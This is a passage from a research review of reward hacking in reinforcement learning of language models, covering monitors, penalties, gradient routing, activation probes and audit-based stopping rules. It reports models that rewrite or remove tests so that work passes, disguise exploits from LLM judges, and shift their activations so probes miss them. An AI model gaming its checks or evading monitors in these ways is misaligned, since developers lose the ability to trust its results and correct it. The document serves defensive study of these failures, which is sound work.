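| Keep their reward | 1.00 |
| Drop them and recalculate | 2.00 |
| Give them the reward of a failed attempt | 2.65 |

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of shift in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, after fine-tuning that left exploits in 4.7% of its responses. Their monitor flagged only responses that replaced the test with one that always passes. Under a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test, but in about 26% of responses it instead removed the check that limits how often it can use each number, so the monitor would have flagged no exploits.

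Khalifa and colleagues had better results on the same puzzle with a penalty for exploits in general, which kept the exploit rate below 20% while the model continued to improve at the real task. Removing exploits from the fine-tuning data before RL kept the rate near zero throughout. Both methods, like Punjwani and Goldblum's separate explorer and student, need someone to recognize the exploits.

A model can also learn to disguise an exploit it already uses. When Wong and colleagues trained against the LLM judge, the share of exploits followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss exploits with either feature, but the correlations were only about −0.03, so the features explain very little of the judge's failure.

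With the probe, the model first learned exploits that it had missed from the start. Later, the model's activations shifted so that the probe gave similar exploits lower scores. Dropping flagged rollouts prevented this shift, but the model still learned the exploits that the probe already missed. With LLM judges, dropping flagged rollouts worked no better than penalizing them.

Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random errors did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A model can't learn which exploits will get past a monitor that fails at random.

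A stronger judge also helped. Models trained against GLM 5.1 reached a coding score of 19.4%, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, although the two judges were similarly accurate beforehand. Adding a second judge may help less than hoped. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge in a biography-writing environment, where the exploit is to invent facts. Exploitation fell by 86.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training. The corresponding version used a probe and dropped flagged rollouts, and it reduced exploitation by only 9 points.

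### Gradient routing

Gradient routing still rewards exploits but confines much of what the model learns from them to weights that developers can delete. Ward and colleagues add two small sets of weights, called adapters, to a frozen model. Ordinary rollouts update both adapters. Rollouts flagged by a monitor update only the "forget" adapter, and those updates count double. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter and keep the other. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for evading it.

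On the arithmetic puzzle, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of responses during training. After one adapter was deleted, the model used close to zero exploits of any kind, and its solve rate on a version without the loophole was about 16 percentage points higher than before RL. When Ward and colleagues instead updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, the model solved about as many puzzles but still used exploits in about 22% of responses. Deleting an adapter therefore doesn't by itself explain the near-zero exploit rate.

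Even here, the missed exploit in the group of eight has an advantage of 1.6 instead of 1.0, because the method leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average. But the model still gets rewarded for the exploits it already uses, so it has less to gain from new ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that this is why undetected exploits didn't spread in the puzzle. If so, the protection depends on the model learning a detectable exploit early. If the monitor can't detect the exploit with the highest exposure, both adapters may learn it.

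The method can also reduce exploration. If the full model ends up writing only exploits, it samples no honest solutions to learn from. To maintain performance when the forget adapter is removed, Ward and colleagues also trained the model without it on LeetCode problems that had no loophole. Their RL monitors were simple rules with deliberately chosen blind spots, so we don't know how well routing would work with an LLM judge.

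### Changing advantages based on internal representations

A trainer can look for signs of exploits in the model's activations instead of its text. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) wrote pairs of sentences about everyday settings that differed mainly in whether someone was taking an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a "shortcut direction". They then scored each rollout along this direction and reduced its reward if the score was above the group's average.

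Their more successful version multiplies the reward $r$. With $z$ for the standardized shortcut score,

$$r' = r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\quad \text{if } z>0$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $z=0$ towards 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An exploit normally earns 3.5 points. If its shortcut score is one standard deviation above average, it earns 0.94 with $\alpha=1$ and −1.62 with $\alpha=2$. A failed honest attempt that compiles and has a below-average score earns 0.5. The exploit therefore still earns more than the honest failure when $\alpha=1$, but loses points when $\alpha=2$. This probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 reduced the exploit rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

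The other version subtracts $\alpha z$ from the reward, which leaves the same exploit with 1.5 points at $\alpha=2$. The table compares both versions with other methods. Each cell gives the exploit rate, followed by the share of LeetCode problems the model solved when it couldn't change the tests:

| Method | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 / 1.2 | 78.9 / 1.9 | 79.0 / 11.5 | 75.2 / 14.0 |
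| Suppress the direction while sampling | 72.3 / 6.1 | 53.4 / 3.0 | – | – |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6 / 8.1 | 23.6 / 4.3 | – | – |
| Subtract from the reward | 64.8 / 4.2 | 47.8 / 3.0 | 47.9 / 13.2 | 44.0 / 16.2 |
| Multiply the reward | 24.9 / 12.0 | 15.1 / 5.1 | 18.1 / 20.1 | 16.0 / 24.5 |
| Train without the loophole | 2.5 / 15.2 | 1.9 / 6.8 | – | – |

Multiplying the reward worked best of the interventions, but all four models still exploited 15% to 25% of problems, possibly because the score is relative to the group. If all eight rollouts are exploits, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward. Training could then favor exploits that look less like shortcuts internally. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during RL, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty.

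The paper also describes the method inconsistently. In one place, it takes the activations from the last token of the prompt, which would be the same for every rollout in a group, so no rollout could score above average. Elsewhere, it describes scoring each rollout's own activations, which is presumably what the experiments did.

Another approach constrains how the model represents the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes drift from a reference model only on the prompt tokens, so it does not directly limit the variety of responses. On three tasks, this kept exploit rates below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. An ordinary KL penalty can also delay exploits, as Golechha and colleagues found, but it also makes new solutions harder to learn.

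Outside language models, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski) separates discovery from reinforcement more directly. The agent treats each new experience as a possible change to itself and predicts how training would go with and without that experience. The method is for agents that learn the value of actions, so using it with GRPO would take further work.

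### Keeping honest reward available

Exploits have less of an advantage when honest attempts often succeed. Wong and colleagues compared their usual problems with an easier set of the same size. The model initially solved 20% of the usual problems and 49% of the easier ones. Without a monitor, the exploit took over in all runs on the usual set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set. When it took over on the easier set, it did so about 70 steps later on average, and final coding scores were about 4 points higher. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the exploit.

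Wu and Tang tested the role of honest reward more directly by limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 made the exploit take over sooner in both models, on the same problems. This suggests that exploration can reduce exploitation when it finds enough honest solutions. Choosing the order of problems by simulation, as Deng and colleagues did, is another way to help the model keep finding them.

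### From audit to stopping rule

Before RL, developers can sample from the model at the temperature and top-p planned for training. They can then search the samples for known exploit patterns, run a stricter verifier on the responses that the planned verifier accepts to find unknown exploits, and measure how often the planned verifier accepts each pattern. This is practical because it needs few samples compared with training. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples for each measurement, about 5% of the rollouts in one training run.

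Suppose 6 of 4,000 samples contain an exploit that the verifier accepts 80% of the time. A training step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt would then produce about 0.31 rewarded exploits on average. With 64 rollouts per prompt, it would produce about 1.2. Because the estimate is based on only six exploits, the first figure could plausibly be between 0.11 and 0.67. If the planned temperature changes, developers would have to sample again.

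No level of exposure is safe in every set-up. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, and this threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs with new judges. But the `run_tests()` exploit started with an exposure of at most 0.23 and still took over within about 100 steps, in a set-up with a learning rate 70 times as high, among other differences. Developers would therefore need a few pilot runs to find the threshold for their own set-up.

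For each exploit, the run should record when the model first samples it, when the verifier first rewards it and when it starts to spread. A long gap between the first two events suggests that the verifier is rejecting most attempts. The gap between the second and third is the time available to patch the verifier. The detector that records these events shouldn't affect the reward, so that training can't directly favor exploits the detector misses.

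Developers could also catch unknown exploits by running hidden tests on responses the verifier accepts. If 1% of accepted responses are exploits, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided the tests can detect it. A run with 256 rollouts per step, a quarter of them accepted, produces 300 accepted responses in about five steps.

The stopping rule needs a threshold fixed in advance. For an exploit that starts in 0.2% of responses, a reasonable rule might be to pause when at least 5 of the 256 rollouts in a step contain it. If the exploit stayed at its starting rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 7% of 400-step runs, and requiring 5 or more in two consecutive steps would almost eliminate false alarms. Checks also have to be frequent. If the odds of an exploit grow by 26% per step, as they did for one of Prime Intellect's hidden words, it goes from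 2% to half of responses in about 17 steps.

After a pause, the developers would patch the verifier, repeat the audit and restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit was first rewarded. Continuing from the latest checkpoint is riskier, because training may already have made related exploits more common. A single patch may not be enough, since another exploit can soon replace the blocked one, as happened when Lyu and colleagues simulated patches.

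### An experiment on exploration settings

We can't tell from these interventions whether temperature, clipping or an entropy term makes exploits appear sooner. An experiment could test this by running all eight combinations of two temperatures, two upper clipping limits and two entropy coefficients, such as 1.0 and 1.2, 0.2 and 0.28, and 0 and 0.001, respectively. Each run would use the same starting model, problems, number of rollouts and group size.

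For a valid comparison, the runs need several updates per batch, unlike those of Wong and colleagues, or the clipping limit would have no effect. They should also sample without a top-p cutoff, and the trainer should treat temperature the same way in every run.

The number of seeds needed depends on how large an effect the experiment should detect. Suppose the aim is to detect a doubling of the hazard, which is the chance of onset at each step among runs that haven't reached it. By a standard calculation for comparing two equal groups, about 65 runs must reach onset for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Nine seeds per combination would give 72 runs, and every run contributes to the comparison for all three settings. That is enough to detect their separate effects if at least 65 runs reach onset. Detecting whether two settings reinforce each other takes about four times as many. The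 72 runs would take about 350 GPU-hours, based on the average of 4.8 GPU-hours for a main run by Lyu and colleagues.

The same work's statistical model gives a rough guide to the effect size, estimating that the hazard rises 10.5-fold for each unit of log exposure, with an interval from 5.1 to 58.8. If this held across training settings, a 20% increase in an exploit's exposure would multiply the hazard by only about 1.5, and detecting that would take about 170 runs with onset. Doubling the exposure would multiply the hazard by about five and would take far fewer runs to detect.

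Some runs will end without exploitation, and the analysis should treat them as censored, meaning that onset comes after the last step if it comes at all. Suppose that three of five runs with one setting reach onset at steps 100, 120 and 140, and the other two have not reached it when they end at step 400. Five runs with another setting reach it at steps 200, 220, 240, 260 and 280. Leaving out the two unfinished runs gives averages of 120 and 240, which makes the first setting look much worse, while counting their onset as step 400 gives 232 and 240, which makes the settings look nearly the same. Survival analysis can include all ten runs without assigning a made-up onset step to the unfinished ones. Runs that collapse into gibberish need a separate category, because otherwise a setting that destroys the model would seem to protect against exploits.

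Onset should also be defined as the point when exploits reach a fixed share of responses, such as 10%, measured at the same temperature for every model. Under Wong and colleagues' definition, a setting that lowers honest accuracy can make onset earlier without producing more exploits. Measuring exploits in the training rollouts has a similar problem, since a higher sampling temperature changes how often they appear before the model has learned anything.

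A setting that leads to exploitation in fewer steps may also speed up honest learning. To separate the two effects, each run should have a control run with the same settings and seed but no loophole. For example, exploitation might begin at step 80 with setting A and step 120 with setting B. If A's control is as accurate at step 80 as B's is at step 120, A has only sped up learning overall. If A's control is less accurate, A makes exploitation start earlier relative to what the model has learned.

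Two smaller sets of runs could show where any difference comes from. In the first, the verifier would recognize and reject the known exploit, so the settings could affect only how often the model samples it. In the second, every run would start from a model fine-tuned to write the exploit in about 2% of responses, so discovery would no longer delay onset. A setting that speeds up onset only in the second set would be acting mainly on reinforcement.
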